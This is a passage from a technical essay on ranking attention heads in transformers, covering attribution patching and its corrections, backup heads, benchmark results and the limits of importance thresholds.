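This method, called attribution patching, multiplies the gradient by the replacement minus the original. One forward pass on each prompt gives the outputs $z$ and $z'$ of all heads. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, then gives the gradients for all heads in a single backward pass. For GPT-2 small and 1,000 pairs of prompts, this replaces 144,000 patched runs with 2,000 forward passes and 1,000 backward passes.

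The gradient score that Michel and colleagues used for pruning is a special case of this estimate. When $z' = 0$, the estimate becomes $-z^\top \nabla f(z)$, and they averaged its absolute value over the data.

Kramár and colleagues recommend ranking all components by the estimate, then patching the top ones to measure their actual effects. Patching reveals which of these the estimate ranked too high, but it can't recover components ranked too low, because those never get patched. The team therefore focused on these misses. In tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, they found two common causes.

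### Flat curves and effects that cancel

The first cause is saturated attention. When a head places nearly all its attention on one token, a small change in its query or key barely changes the attention weights, so the gradient is close to zero. A large change could still shift the head's attention entirely to other tokens.

When a head attends over two tokens, the weight on the first is $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the first token's attention score minus the second's. At $d = 8$ the weight is 0.9997 and its slope is 0.0003. If patching a key moves $d$ to −2, the weight falls by 0.88, but the first-order estimate of the change is −10 × 0.0003, a fall of about 0.003.

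Kramár and colleagues fix this by recalculating the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key and using the gradient only for what comes after. Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. However, the correction applies only to the softmax immediately after the patched query or key. An S-inhibition head in the IOI circuit acts by changing the queries of the name movers, so the estimated effect of patching its output still relies on the gradient through their attention.

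The second cause is cancellation between a head's direct effect and the compensation from later components. If a head has a direct effect of −3 and later components compensate by 2.7, its true total effect is −0.3. If the gradient overstates the compensation by about 11%, the estimate is −3 + 3 = 0, and the head drops to the bottom of the ranking. Heads with strong self-repair are therefore especially easy to miss. In one experiment, cancellation could explain two of the three largest misses among MLP neurons. Those two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, but the third had no direct effect.

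The team's remedy, GradDrop, repeats the estimate once for each layer $\ell$ of the model. Each time it blocks the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream, and then it averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates $\hat{I}_\ell$:

$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big|\hat{I}_\ell\big|$$

$L$ is the number of layers, and we divide by $L-1$ because blocking the head's own layer always gives zero. Suppose that in a 12-layer model all the compensation in the example comes from one layer. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of −3, and blocking any other gives 0. The score is 3/11, or 0.27, which is enough to move the head off the bottom of the ranking. This method needs up to one extra backward pass per layer.

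Kramár and colleagues use the name AtP* for attribution patching with both corrections. It found the most important components with less compute than the alternatives they tried, which included patching components in groups. For attention on a whole set of prompts, they recommend only the first correction, because the cancellations vary between prompts and averaging already removes much of the problem.

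The AtP* paper judges every method by how well it matches real patching, which itself gives a low score to a head with good backups. The paper notes that GradDrop may partly make up for this, since blocking a layer also blocks any compensation from that layer. When GradDrop and real patching disagree about such a head, GradDrop is therefore not necessarily wrong.

### Gradients along the way

Another way to deal with flat curves is to measure the gradient at several points between the two prompts. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, adapted this from integrated gradients, an older method for scoring input words. They score connections between components, of which GPT-2 small has 32,491, but the idea works for heads too. The model runs on blends of the two prompts' input embeddings, $x$ for the original and $x'$ for the corrupted prompt, and the gradients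 are averaged over $m$ steps:

$$\hat{I} = (z' - z)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla f\Big|_{\text{input } x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')}$$

In the two-token example, five evenly spaced steps put $d$ at 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The slopes average 0.075, so the estimated change is −0.75. The true change is −0.88, and the ordinary estimate was −0.003. Hanna and colleagues also found five steps sufficient in practice. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap (2026)* uses the method to find circuits before editing a model's knowledge, and gives saturation as the reason.

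Hanna and colleagues compared circuits built from ordinary gradients, integrated gradients and real patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. On subject–verb agreement, the circuit from ordinary gradients was completely unfaithful until it had 1,000 connections, partly because many of the selected heads had no selected inputs. Integrated gradients avoided this problem. On the IOI task, with the logit difference as the metric, both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while real patching quickly passed 0.8.

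Which of the two shortcuts agrees better with real patching depends on how agreement is measured. Integrated gradients had the higher correlation with the real patching scores on every task, above 0.8, but ordinary gradients matched the real ranking better over the full list of connections. Most connections on that list hardly matter. Among the top 50 or so, where mistakes do the most damage to a circuit, integrated gradients agreed better with real patching.

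### Redundancy inside a single head

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, found a form of compensation within a single head. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two tokens that carry the same information. If only one token's attention score falls, the softmax moves the weight to the other token, so the head's output changes only when both scores fall.

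The gradient is zero here as well. Let $s_j$ be the attention weight on token $j$ and $g_j$ the rate at which the metric changes with that weight. The gradient with respect to the token's attention score $a_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

If three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and $g$ values of 1, 1 and 0, the first token gets 0.5 × (0.5 × 0 + 0 × 1) = 0. Integrated gradients would help only if the balance changed somewhere between the two prompts.

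Edin and colleagues therefore alter the backward pass in three ways. One is to flatten the attention weights before computing the gradient, so that less relevant tokens enter the comparison. If the weights become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the same formula gives 0.4 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.08, and the token no longer looks irrelevant. Another is to hold the divisor of each normalisation fixed, which removes the rescaling that Rushing and Nanda identified as a source of self-repair.

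The third change corrects double counting. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, and both may depend on the same earlier output. If that output is 3, and the query weights multiply it by 4 and the key weights by 5, then the query is 12, the key is 15 and the score is 180. Setting the output to zero removes all 180. The gradient estimate is 3 × (4 × 15 + 12 × 5) = 360, because it counts the change once through the query and again through the key. Edin and colleagues halve the gradient at such products.

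They report the best results so far on the circuit-finding part of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a shared set of tasks and models. Their method tries to reproduce the effect of changing several interacting components together, whereas attribution patching tries to reproduce the effect of changing one at a time. This is closer to what is needed to find redundant parts. But the method targets redundancy inside the softmax and the normalisation, and none of the three changes specifically addresses a backup head in a later layer.

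### Different methods, different rankings

Two careful researchers can rank the same heads differently even if neither uses gradients. Miller and colleagues list six choices behind every ablation experiment: how finely to divide the model, whether to replace components, connections or whole paths, what to put in their place, at which token positions, in which direction, and whether to replace the circuit or everything else. They compared seven well-known studies, and no two had made the same six choices. Their experiments measure the faithfulness of circuits, but most of these choices also affect the score of a single head.

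In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) got different results from ablating heads and from restoring them in a corrupted run. TabPFN predicts missing values in tables, and their version has 18 layers with three of the relevant heads in each. On a task where the answer is $a \times b + c$, Head 2 in layer 0 stood out under ablation, with an effect of 0.076 standard deviations, about five times that of the strongest Head 0 or Head 1 in any layer. Under restoration, the effect of Head 2 peaked in layer 6, at 0.228, and the other two heads had similar effects, with Head 0 at 0.228 in layer 13 and Head 1 at 0.196 in layer 12.

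Head 2 of layer 0 and Head 2 of layer 6 are separate heads with separate weights, although Gupta and colleagues describe them as one head that is most necessary in one layer and most restorable in another. Ablation and restoration therefore put different heads at the top of the ranking. A plausible reason is that removing a head in the first layer disturbs everything after it, while restoring it alone achieves little when the other heads in that layer still pass on corrupted information. On a second task with 50 inputs, restoring some late heads moved the prediction further from the right answer. These results come from two synthetic tasks in one unusual model, so they can't show how common such disagreements are.

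Scores that involve no intervention raise a further problem. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) studied a classifier that detects prompt injections, inputs that try to make a language model disregard its instructions. Their influence score for head $h$ in layer $k$ is a product of three numbers:

$$S_{k,h} = \Delta_{k,h}\; C_{k,h}\; \alpha_k$$

The score combines three quantities. $\Delta_{k,h}$ is how far the head's output pushes the decision towards "injection" when the final classification weights are applied to it directly. $C_{k,h}$ is the head's share of its layer's attention output, and $\alpha_k$ is the layer's share of all the layers' contributions. The score takes little compute, but it leaves out any effect the head has through later components.

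The score was tested by ablating the six highest-scoring heads and running the classifier on 30,000 prompts. Accuracy fell from about 0.951 to 0.944 when the heads were chosen for their role in detecting attacks, and to 0.946 when they were chosen for their role in passing harmless prompts. For harmless prompts, removing the six heads ranked highest by $\Delta_{k,h}$ alone lowered accuracy more than removing the six ranked highest by the full score.

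Bouger and colleagues interpret the small losses as a sign of redundancy, but leave testing this hypothesis to future work. The heads may also matter less than their scores suggest. Or they may affect the logits substantially without changing many decisions, since a classifier that is right 95% of the time probably has a large margin on most prompts. Recording the logits would show whether this last explanation is correct. If other heads did compensate, their direct effects should rise after the ablation.

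## The argument for scoring heads instead of tracing whole circuits

A ranking of heads gives no information about how the heads work together, which is the point of tracing a circuit. The usual reason for settling for a ranking is cost. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can establish a complete circuit in a large model at an acceptable cost.
2. The attention head is a suitable unit to score.
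3. For the purpose at hand, it is enough to know which heads matter most.
4. Other components make up for only part of a removed head's contribution, so the scores still carry information.

Anyone who accepts all four claims can score heads without tracing the whole circuit. The evidence is stronger for some of the claims than for others, and whether a ranking of heads is enough depends on how it will be used.

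### Whether complete circuits cost too much

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs. A model with 80 layers of 64 heads has 5,120 heads and about 13.1 million pairs. If it took one second to ablate a pair and measure the effect over a sample of prompts, testing every pair would take under three hours in GPT-2 small and five months in the larger model. Testing the larger model's 22 billion triples at the same rate would take about 700 years. In a model of that size, each test would probably take longer than one second.

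The number of connections grows about as fast as the number of pairs. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections and the larger model has about 39.7 million, counting the query, key and value inputs of each head separately.

The 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has 80 layers with 64 heads each. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tries to find the circuit this model uses to answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam-style questions. The 7-billion-parameter version got 26% of these right when it had to give a letter, about what guessing would achieve, while the 70-billion version got 68%. The paper studies only how the model selects the letter that goes with the right answer and leaves aside how it determines which answer is right.

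They first calculated every component's direct effect on the logit of the right letter, compared with the average over A, B, C and D. On 128 prompts, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) accounted for 80% of all the positive direct effects. The course notes in *Circuit Discovery* (Yao and Prakash, 2024) mistakenly describe all 45 as heads. The team then patched in the outputs of all 45 together from a prompt with a different answer, which was enough to make the model give that other answer with most of its usual accuracy.

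These 45 components are only the end of the circuit. When Lieberum and colleagues patched them one at a time, the total effects tracked the direct effects "only somewhat". The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, which the team could not satisfactorily explain. Head 18 of layer 24 had a far larger total effect than direct effect, because it brings information about the right answer's text to the final position, where later heads use it to find the letter. The team traced inputs mainly for one group of heads, and their circuit diagram includes connections they had not confirmed. They also suspected that backup behaviour had distorted some of the patching results. An exhaustive completeness check was infeasible, since the 45 components alone have 35 trillion subsets.

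Scoring components and inspecting the high-scoring ones was the part of the analysis that scaled to 70 billion parameters. This supports the case for ranking, but the study dates from 2023, and researchers have since automated much of the search for circuits.

### How far automation has come

ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, automates patching with a greedy search over connections. The search takes at least one run of the model per connection. Edge attribution patching applies attribution patching to connections, so the number of runs doesn't grow with the number of connections.

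Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared such methods in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, on models of up to 8 billion parameters. They ran the gradient methods on every model but exact patching of connections only on GPT-2 small and a model with half a billion parameters. They say exact patching becomes intractable as models grow.

To compare methods without choosing a circuit size, the benchmark keeps the highest-scoring fraction $k$ of connections, ablates the rest, and repeats this for values of $k$ from 0.1% to 100%. With $F$ for the average logit difference, $M$ for the full model and $\varnothing$ for the model with everything ablated, the share of the behaviour that a circuit $C_k$ recovers is

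$$\phi(C_k) = \frac{F(C_k) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

and the main score is the average distance between this share and 1:

$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - \phi(C_k)\big|\, dk$$

A score of 0 means circuits of every size match the full model. Randomly chosen circuits scored around 0.7. Circuits found with integrated gradients in the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 scored 0.01 on the IOI task, 0.00 on arithmetic, and between 0.11 and 0.22 on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Finding a faithful circuit in a model of this size therefore no longer takes too much compute.

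A circuit could score well on the benchmark without being complete, because the benchmark does not remove the same parts from the circuit and the model. The model could have an unused backup for the whole circuit. Mueller and colleagues also point out that exact patching and the gradient methods both score each connection independently, and that these scores may not predict the effect of removing several connections at once.

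The benchmark includes one model that the researchers trained to implement a known circuit. In that model, the best gradient method ranked a true connection above a false one 81% of the time. Exact patching did so only 28% of the time, which is worse than random scores. This may be because it was so slow that the researchers used fewer examples, but it shows that measurements that take more compute don't guarantee a better circuit.

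A later competition on the same benchmark produced further gains but no clear winner. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that one team filtered out connections whose scores were positive on some samples of a task and negative on others, and got some of the best results in the competition. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, however, its method scored 0.45, compared with 0.09 for ordinary gradients.

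Anthropic's attribution graphs instead replace the MLP neurons with a larger set of features, few of which are active at any one time, and trace how these features influence one another on a single prompt. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced Anthropic's release of tools for making such graphs of open-weights models, describes the graphs as "(partially)" showing the model's steps.

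The largest gap in the first graphs was that they treated attention patterns as fixed. They could show that a model wrote "Sally" because of an earlier "Sally", but not why it had attended to that word. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) say in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that this made the graphs useless for many prompts. They partly fixed the problem by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features and recording how much each head contributes to each connection in the graph. The method still can't automatically identify why a head did not attend somewhere else, which can matter just as much.

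### AI agents as circuit analysts

Even with an automated search, someone has to run follow-up experiments and work out what the components do. AI agents could take over this work. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested one on six circuits that human researchers had published. The agent received the list of components in each circuit, so it only had to explain what they did. It formed hypotheses and tested them with patching and attention patterns, using about 14 tool calls per component.

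Its explanations agreed fairly well with the published ones. But a simpler system did about equally well, even though the same model was given a fixed set of results once and could not run experiments.

This agreement is weak evidence of skill. Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind both systems, could recite the IOI circuit from memory, including head numbers and roles. It got some details wrong, and only three of the five heads it listed as duplicate-token heads have that role in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Memory can't fully explain the systems' performance, though, since it dropped when Haklay and colleagues heavily scrambled the experimental results.

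The IOI circuit in this test also had 18 heads in six classes. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads in seven classes, and leaving out their eight backup name movers gives the same counts as in the test, so the agent apparently never had to explain a backup head.

Opus 4.1 is a 2025 model, and newer ones may do much better. I expect human labour to become a weaker reason for not tracing whole circuits. Checking an agent's work will still be hard, because few circuits are known well enough to compare it against, and descriptions of those may have been in the model's training data.

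### Whether the head is a suitable unit

Heads are convenient to score. As Kadem and Zheng note, each head computes its attention independently, so an experimenter can disable one and leave the others running. Many heads also seem to have specialised roles, such as linking a verb to its object.

A head's role on one set of prompts may not hold on other text. Earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 of Pythia-160M a previous-token head. When Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 examples of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. Kamath and colleagues label each head by what it does on the prompt under study and don't generally expect it to have only that role on other text.

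This objection is less serious for rankings than for circuit diagrams, because you can score a head without labeling its function. It still matters when a head does two things on the same prompts. If one raises the logit difference by 2 and the other lowers it by 1.5, ablating the head lowers the logit difference by only 0.5, so the head looks minor.

Often only a small part of a head is involved in a task. In Chinchilla, Lieberum and colleagues studied the heads that attend to the correct answer letter in multiple-choice questions and copy it. They could compress these heads' queries and keys from 128 dimensions to three without weakening the effect. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the performance. The other dimensions are presumably useful on other text, and a score for the whole head can't separate them from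 the few used in the task.

A ranking of heads also leaves out the MLP layers, which made up 13 of the 45 components in the Chinchilla circuit. Most of these layers strongly favoured one or two particular letters when those letters were the correct answer.

It is less clear what to score instead. The other half of Mueller and colleagues' benchmark tests how well different units isolate a single piece of information, such as the position of the right answer in a list. Directions trained for this purpose did best. Features from sparse autoencoders, a popular unsupervised method for finding interpretable directions, did no better than plain neurons. But researchers must decide what information to look for before they can train a direction, so trained directions are poorly suited to a first search through the model.

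Rankings of whole components appear to do worse on the benchmark than rankings of connections. With integrated gradients, rankings of heads and MLP layers scored between 0.18 and 0.67, while rankings of connections scored between 0.00 and 0.22 (lower is better). Mueller and colleagues think this is because including a component counts as including all its outgoing connections.

That penalty is large. In GPT-2 small, the 26 heads of the IOI circuit have 3,641 outgoing connections, or 11% of the total. Adding the MLP layers and input embeddings, which the circuit also needs, raises this to 20%. If smaller circuits recovered nothing, even a perfect ranking of components would score about 0.2 on this task. The actual score was 0.27, so most of the gap may come from how the benchmark measures size.

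On a second measure, circuits score higher if they favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does. Arad and colleagues list component rankings as the best method on this measure for simple multiple-choice questions in two of the three models tested, though in one of those two the margin was only 0.01.

Heads are therefore a reasonable unit for finding where a model moves information between positions, though a poor one for explaining a whole computation.

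### Retrieval heads, the best case for a ranking

The most successful head ranking so far is of retrieval heads, which copy information from a long text into the model's answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found them with a needle-in-a-haystack test in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park inside a long, unrelated text, then asked the model for the best thing to do in San Francisco.

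A head counts as copying a token if two things are true when the model writes it: the head attends most to a position inside the hidden sentence, and the token at that position is the one the model writes. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the sentence and $g_h$ the set that head $h$ copies, the head's retrieval score is

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token sentence scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, varying the text's length from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the sentence's position in it. They called a head a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. In each model they tested, about 3 to 6% of heads met this threshold, and 45 to 73% scored exactly zero.

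Unlike most importance scores, which rely on ablation, this one measures what heads do in the intact model, so compensation by other heads can't lower it. However, a backup head that copies nothing until another head is ablated will score zero.

An attention pattern alone doesn't show that a head matters, so Wu and colleagues tested the ranking by disabling heads. Without the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50 out of 100. Disabling 50 random heads had a much smaller effect. Disabling retrieval heads also hurt one model's step-by-step reasoning and its answers to questions about news articles, but hardly affected answers it gave directly from memory.

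### Four uses of a ranking

A ranking like this is enough for choosing where to look. It reduces about a thousand heads to a few dozen, and an irrelevant head takes only some time to rule out. Missing a relevant head is a bigger problem. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the score counts only exact copying. If the text says "physician" and the model writes "doctor", the head that found the word gets no credit. Still, the score is useful enough that *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) uses it as the starting point for improving how models handle long texts.

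Head rankings are harder to use for compressing a model, because compression means removing many heads together. Single-head scores predict such joint effects badly, as Michel and colleagues found in a translation model. But the person compressing the model can measure its performance afterwards and put heads back if it has dropped too far, so the ranking only has to suggest good candidates. This safeguard covers only the tasks tested.

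Identifying retrieval heads could allow a milder form of compression. As a model writes, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and for long texts this cache takes up a lot of memory. Wu and colleagues think some methods for shrinking the cache make models less accurate because they interfere with retrieval heads. They suggest accounting for these heads, for instance by keeping their full cache and trimming that of other heads, but did not test the idea.

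Rankings can also help compare models if they come from the same base model. Retrieval scores in a base model and its later versions had a correlation above 0.8, even after further training on long texts or chat. This is good evidence that the later versions mostly use the same heads to retrieve information.

The correlation between model families was below 0.1, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign of different training recipes. It would probably be low anyway, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Two models trained with the same recipe from different random starting points could have the same kinds of heads under different numbers. It makes more sense to compare how many retrieval heads each family has, or which layers they are in.

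Ranking heads by importance is not enough to show that a model has lost a capability. Suppose a developer disables the ten highest-ranked heads for some dangerous skill and announces that the model no longer has it. This is true only if the remaining heads can't perform the skill, and that can't be determined from their scores in the intact model. In GPT-2 small, removing the three heads with the largest direct effects lowered the logit difference by only 5%.

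The retrieval heads are a less clear example. With only the strongest ones disabled, models could still retrieve part of the hidden sentence. Wu and colleagues say that the heads compensate for each other, but the result would be the same if each head copied its own part of the sentence and the remaining heads kept copying theirs. Showing compensation would require evidence that the remaining heads copy more than before.

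Better evidence comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. To stop it from completing "Aunt" with "Sally", a name from earlier in the prompt, Kamath and colleagues had to change what roughly 3 to 10% of its heads attend to. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads otherwise start attending to the name when earlier ones stop, but they have not studied this in detail.

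Before claiming that a capability is gone, a developer would have to test directly for it after the ablation, with varied prompts and serious attempts to bring it back. These attempts should include further training, since the heads that survived Voita and colleagues' pruning took over some of the lost functions as training continued.

### Whether partial compensation preserves the order

Compensation was incomplete in most measurements so far, so an important head usually keeps a score above zero. A correct ranking also requires the scores to keep the heads in the right order.

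Let $c_A$ and $c_B$ be what heads A and B contribute, with A the more important, and let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the fractions that other components restore when each is removed. An ablation ranks A first only if

$$c_A(1 - r_A) > c_B(1 - r_B)$$

If the model restores the same fraction of each head's contribution, the measured effects rank the heads correctly unless that fraction is 100%. The ranking can be wrong when the fractions differ. For example, if head A contributes 3 and the model restores 70% of it, while head B contributes 1 and the model restores none of it, the measured effects are 0.9 and 1, so B ranks first. With these fractions, A would have to contribute more than about 3.3 times as much as B to rank above it.

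Rushing and Nanda's results suggest that the fractions differ a lot from head to head. They also had the impression that models don't compensate for the loss of previous-token or induction heads. The errors are therefore probably not random. Ranking heads by ablation will tend to place them too low if many others can do the same job, such as copying a name, and too high if no others can. Whether "too high" is a mistake depends on the question, since the model really does rely more on a head that has no replacement.

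For this reason, I would trust large gaps in a ranking and ignore small ones. Comparing direct and total effects helps find doubtful cases among heads that act directly on the output. For example, the two Chinchilla components with the largest direct effects and much smaller total effects are worth checking again.

None of this helps with dormant backup heads, which have hardly any signal to preserve. For example, the score of head 11.2 in intact GPT-2 small would not show how much the head contributes as a backup.

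### What the argument supports

The four premises support ranking heads to decide what to study, and to suggest candidates for pruning if someone then tests the pruned model. They also support comparing rankings across models descended from the same base model. They don't support calling low-ranked heads irrelevant, or saying that a model has lost a capability because its top-ranked heads are gone. Both claims depend on what the rest of the model can do after an ablation, which also makes complete circuits hard to establish.

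Gradient methods need about as much computation to score every connection as to score every head, so researchers who use them have little reason to choose between scoring heads and tracing circuits. The choice matters for real ablations, because in a model the size of Chinchilla, testing every head takes 5,120 measurements and testing every connection takes 39.7 million.

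## What an importance threshold leaves out

Importance scores rank heads but don't set a cutoff, so researchers usually choose a threshold and ignore every head that scores below it. Some of the ignored heads may still matter. A head can score low because other heads compensate when it is removed, or because it is a backup that contributes only when other heads are removed.

### A threshold applied to three heads

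Suppose a model's logit difference is 3. Head A supplies 2 of this, and other parts of the model supply 1. Head B supplies nothing while A is intact, but supplies 1.8 when A is removed. Head C never affects the task.

| Heads ablated | A | B | Other parts | Logit difference | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | |
| A | 0 | 1.8 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
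| A and B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |

A threshold of 0.25 discards all three heads. But removing A and B together reduces the logit difference by 2.0, which is two thirds of its value and ten times the sum of the drops from removing each alone.

Lowering the threshold to 0.1 recovers A, but no threshold includes B and excludes C, because both score exactly 0. Measuring direct effects instead gives A its full score of 2, since B can't compensate, but B and C still score 0. More prompts of the same kind wouldn't distinguish B from C, because B scores 0 as long as A is working.

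### What single-head scores cannot distinguish

*Conditional Co-Ablation* proves a general version of this for scores that depend on only three properties of a single head in the intact model: the head's activation, how fast the output changes with that activation, and the effect of ablating the head alone. Single ablation and attribution patching both give scores of this kind. The paper's first proposition states that a backup head and an irrelevant head can be identical in all three respects, so every such score must be the same for both.

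The proof constructs an example. Let $q$ be 1 while the primary heads are present and 0 once they are gone. The backup head has activation $a_b$ and the irrelevant head has activation $a_n$. Both are 1 normally and 0 after ablation. The logits are

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[q + (1-q)\,a_b\big]\,w$$

where $w$ is what the primary heads normally add and $z_{\text{base}}$ is everything else. While $q = 1$, the bracket equals 1 whatever $a_b$ is. Ablating the backup therefore changes nothing, and the derivative with respect to $a_b$, which is $(1-q)w$, is zero. The irrelevant head doesn't appear in the formula, so its ablation effect and derivative are zero too. Without the primary heads, $q = 0$ and the bracket equals $a_b$. The backup now supplies all of $w$, and ablating it removes $w$ from the output.

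The proposition is only that such a model can exist. The construction assumes a perfectly dormant backup and gives the two heads equal activations. In a trained transformer their outputs would differ, but a researcher would still have to know which differences indicate a backup. The result also doesn't apply to scores that compare heads with one another, or to measurements on an already altered model.

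A backup that is not perfectly dormant gets a nonzero importance score. Suppose B supplies 0.1 while A works and 1.9 once A is gone, and the other parts supply 0.9. Ablating B alone now reduces the total by 0.1, while ablating C still changes nothing, so a low enough threshold includes B and excludes C. However, a head that always supplies 0.1 gets the same score as B, so you can't tell from the score that B could replace most of A.

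Such small effects are also hard to measure. If the drop varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 1, it takes 400 prompts to reduce the standard error to 0.05. An effect of 0.1 is then only two standard errors from zero. In a model with 144 heads, about three irrelevant heads would score that high by chance.

The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are partly active even while the name movers are present. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that the eight backup heads together contribute 0.57 directly to a logit difference of 2.57. Importance scores from the intact model still barely distinguish them from other heads. The paper measures this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup scores higher than a randomly chosen other head. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Single ablation reached 0.60 and attribution patching 0.65. The best score from the intact model,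 attribution patching with the GradDrop correction, reached 0.67.

Even that ranking is of little use near the top, where a threshold would normally go. Its average precision was 0.098, while a random ordering of the 141 candidates, eight of which are backups, would score roughly 0.09 on average. Average precision is calculated by finding, for each backup, the share of backups among the heads ranked at least as high, and then averaging those shares.

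A threshold can easily discard heads that work against the correct answer, even though ablating them has a measurable effect. Ablating a negative name mover raises the logit difference, so its importance score, measured as the drop in that difference, is negative and falls below any positive threshold. Applying the threshold to the absolute value of the score avoids this.

### AND, OR and additive gates

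The bracket in the proof is an OR gate, since its value is 1 if either $q$ or $a_b$ is 1. Chen and colleagues compare OR gates with two other ways in which a component can combine its inputs. An AND gate needs all its inputs, and an additive gate sums them. They illustrate all three with a small network in which two heads write to the same place. If $x$ is the sum of the two heads' outputs, the result $m(x)$ is

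$$\text{AND: } \text{ReLU}(x-1), \qquad \text{OR: } 1-\text{ReLU}(1-x), \qquad \text{additive: } \text{ReLU}(x)$$

where $\text{ReLU}(x)$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Each head outputs 1, except that the second head in the additive gate outputs 1.5.

| Gate | Both heads work | Only the first works | Neither works | Corrupting the second head | Restoring the first head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
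| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Additive | 2.5 | 1 | 0 | −1.5 | +1 |

The AND and OR rows follow the pattern in Heimersheim and Nanda's example of redundant components, while an additive gate responds to both corruption and restoration. A threshold on corruption scores therefore discards the inputs of OR gates, and a threshold on restoration scores discards those of AND gates. Chen and colleagues say that most methods for finding circuits use only corruption.

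To fix this, they measure both effects for every connection and add them. In a greedy search, they use the sum to decide whether to keep a connection. With attribution patching, they add the gradient estimates for the two directions. With Edge Pruning, which learns how much of each connection to keep, they learn separate values for the two directions and average them.

Running the two searches separately also allows the connections to be sorted by gate type. Connections found only by corruption belong to AND gates, those found only by restoration belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to additive gates. This works only if the two circuits are about the same size. If the corruption circuit is much larger, it will contain additive connections that the restoration circuit left out because it was smaller, and these will look like parts of AND gates.

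To check their AND, OR and additive gate labels, Chen and colleagues removed one or two connections into the same component of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. For AND gates, removing two connections did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did little damage. For additive gates, removing two did clearly more damage than removing one. The single removals are weak evidence for the OR label, because connections were given that label for having little effect when corrupted. Only removing two connections tests whether one compensates for the loss of the other.

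Searching in both directions mainly makes circuits more complete. Chen and colleagues compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 connections, on three tasks. Removing a circuit found in both directions reduced the model's performance more than removing one found by corruption alone, which suggests that fewer substitutes remained outside the circuit. The difference was largest for attribution patching.

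The circuits also varied less across random seeds. On the IOI task, pairs of 5,000-connection circuits found by greedy search with different seeds differed in an average of 127 more connections when the search used corruption alone. For Edge Pruning, the average increase was about 510 connections.

Faithfulness hardly changed, except with attribution patching, where corruption alone gave much worse circuits. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show their circuits are better than existing ones.

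In the three-head example, restoring B's saved output would not reveal B, because B supplies nothing in the intact model. Restoring the connections into B could reveal it, because B can then recompute its output while A is still corrupted, and may supply its 1.8. The backup in the proof is easier to find. It is always active and the rest of the model does not use its output, so restoring that saved output is enough. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small seem more like B, since they attend less to "Mary" while the name movers are working.

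### Redundancy in early layers

Redundancy can also distort a ranking differently in different layers. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained transformers with four layers of four heads to reverse or sort lists of numbers, using lists of three to seven numbers for training and eight to eleven for testing. Ye ranked the heads and MLP layers first by how much accuracy fell when each was ablated alone, then by the size of the loss gradient with respect to its weights.

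The two rankings agreed fairly well for reversal, with an average rank correlation of 0.72, but poorly for sorting, where the average was 0.27. In one sorting model the correlation was −0.18. Ye then counted the heads whose two ranks differed by at least six places out of 20. Across the ten sorting models, 21 of the 40 second-layer heads ranked at least that much higher by gradient than by ablation. Of the 40 last-layer heads, 17 ranked at least that much lower by gradient, and none ranked that much higher.

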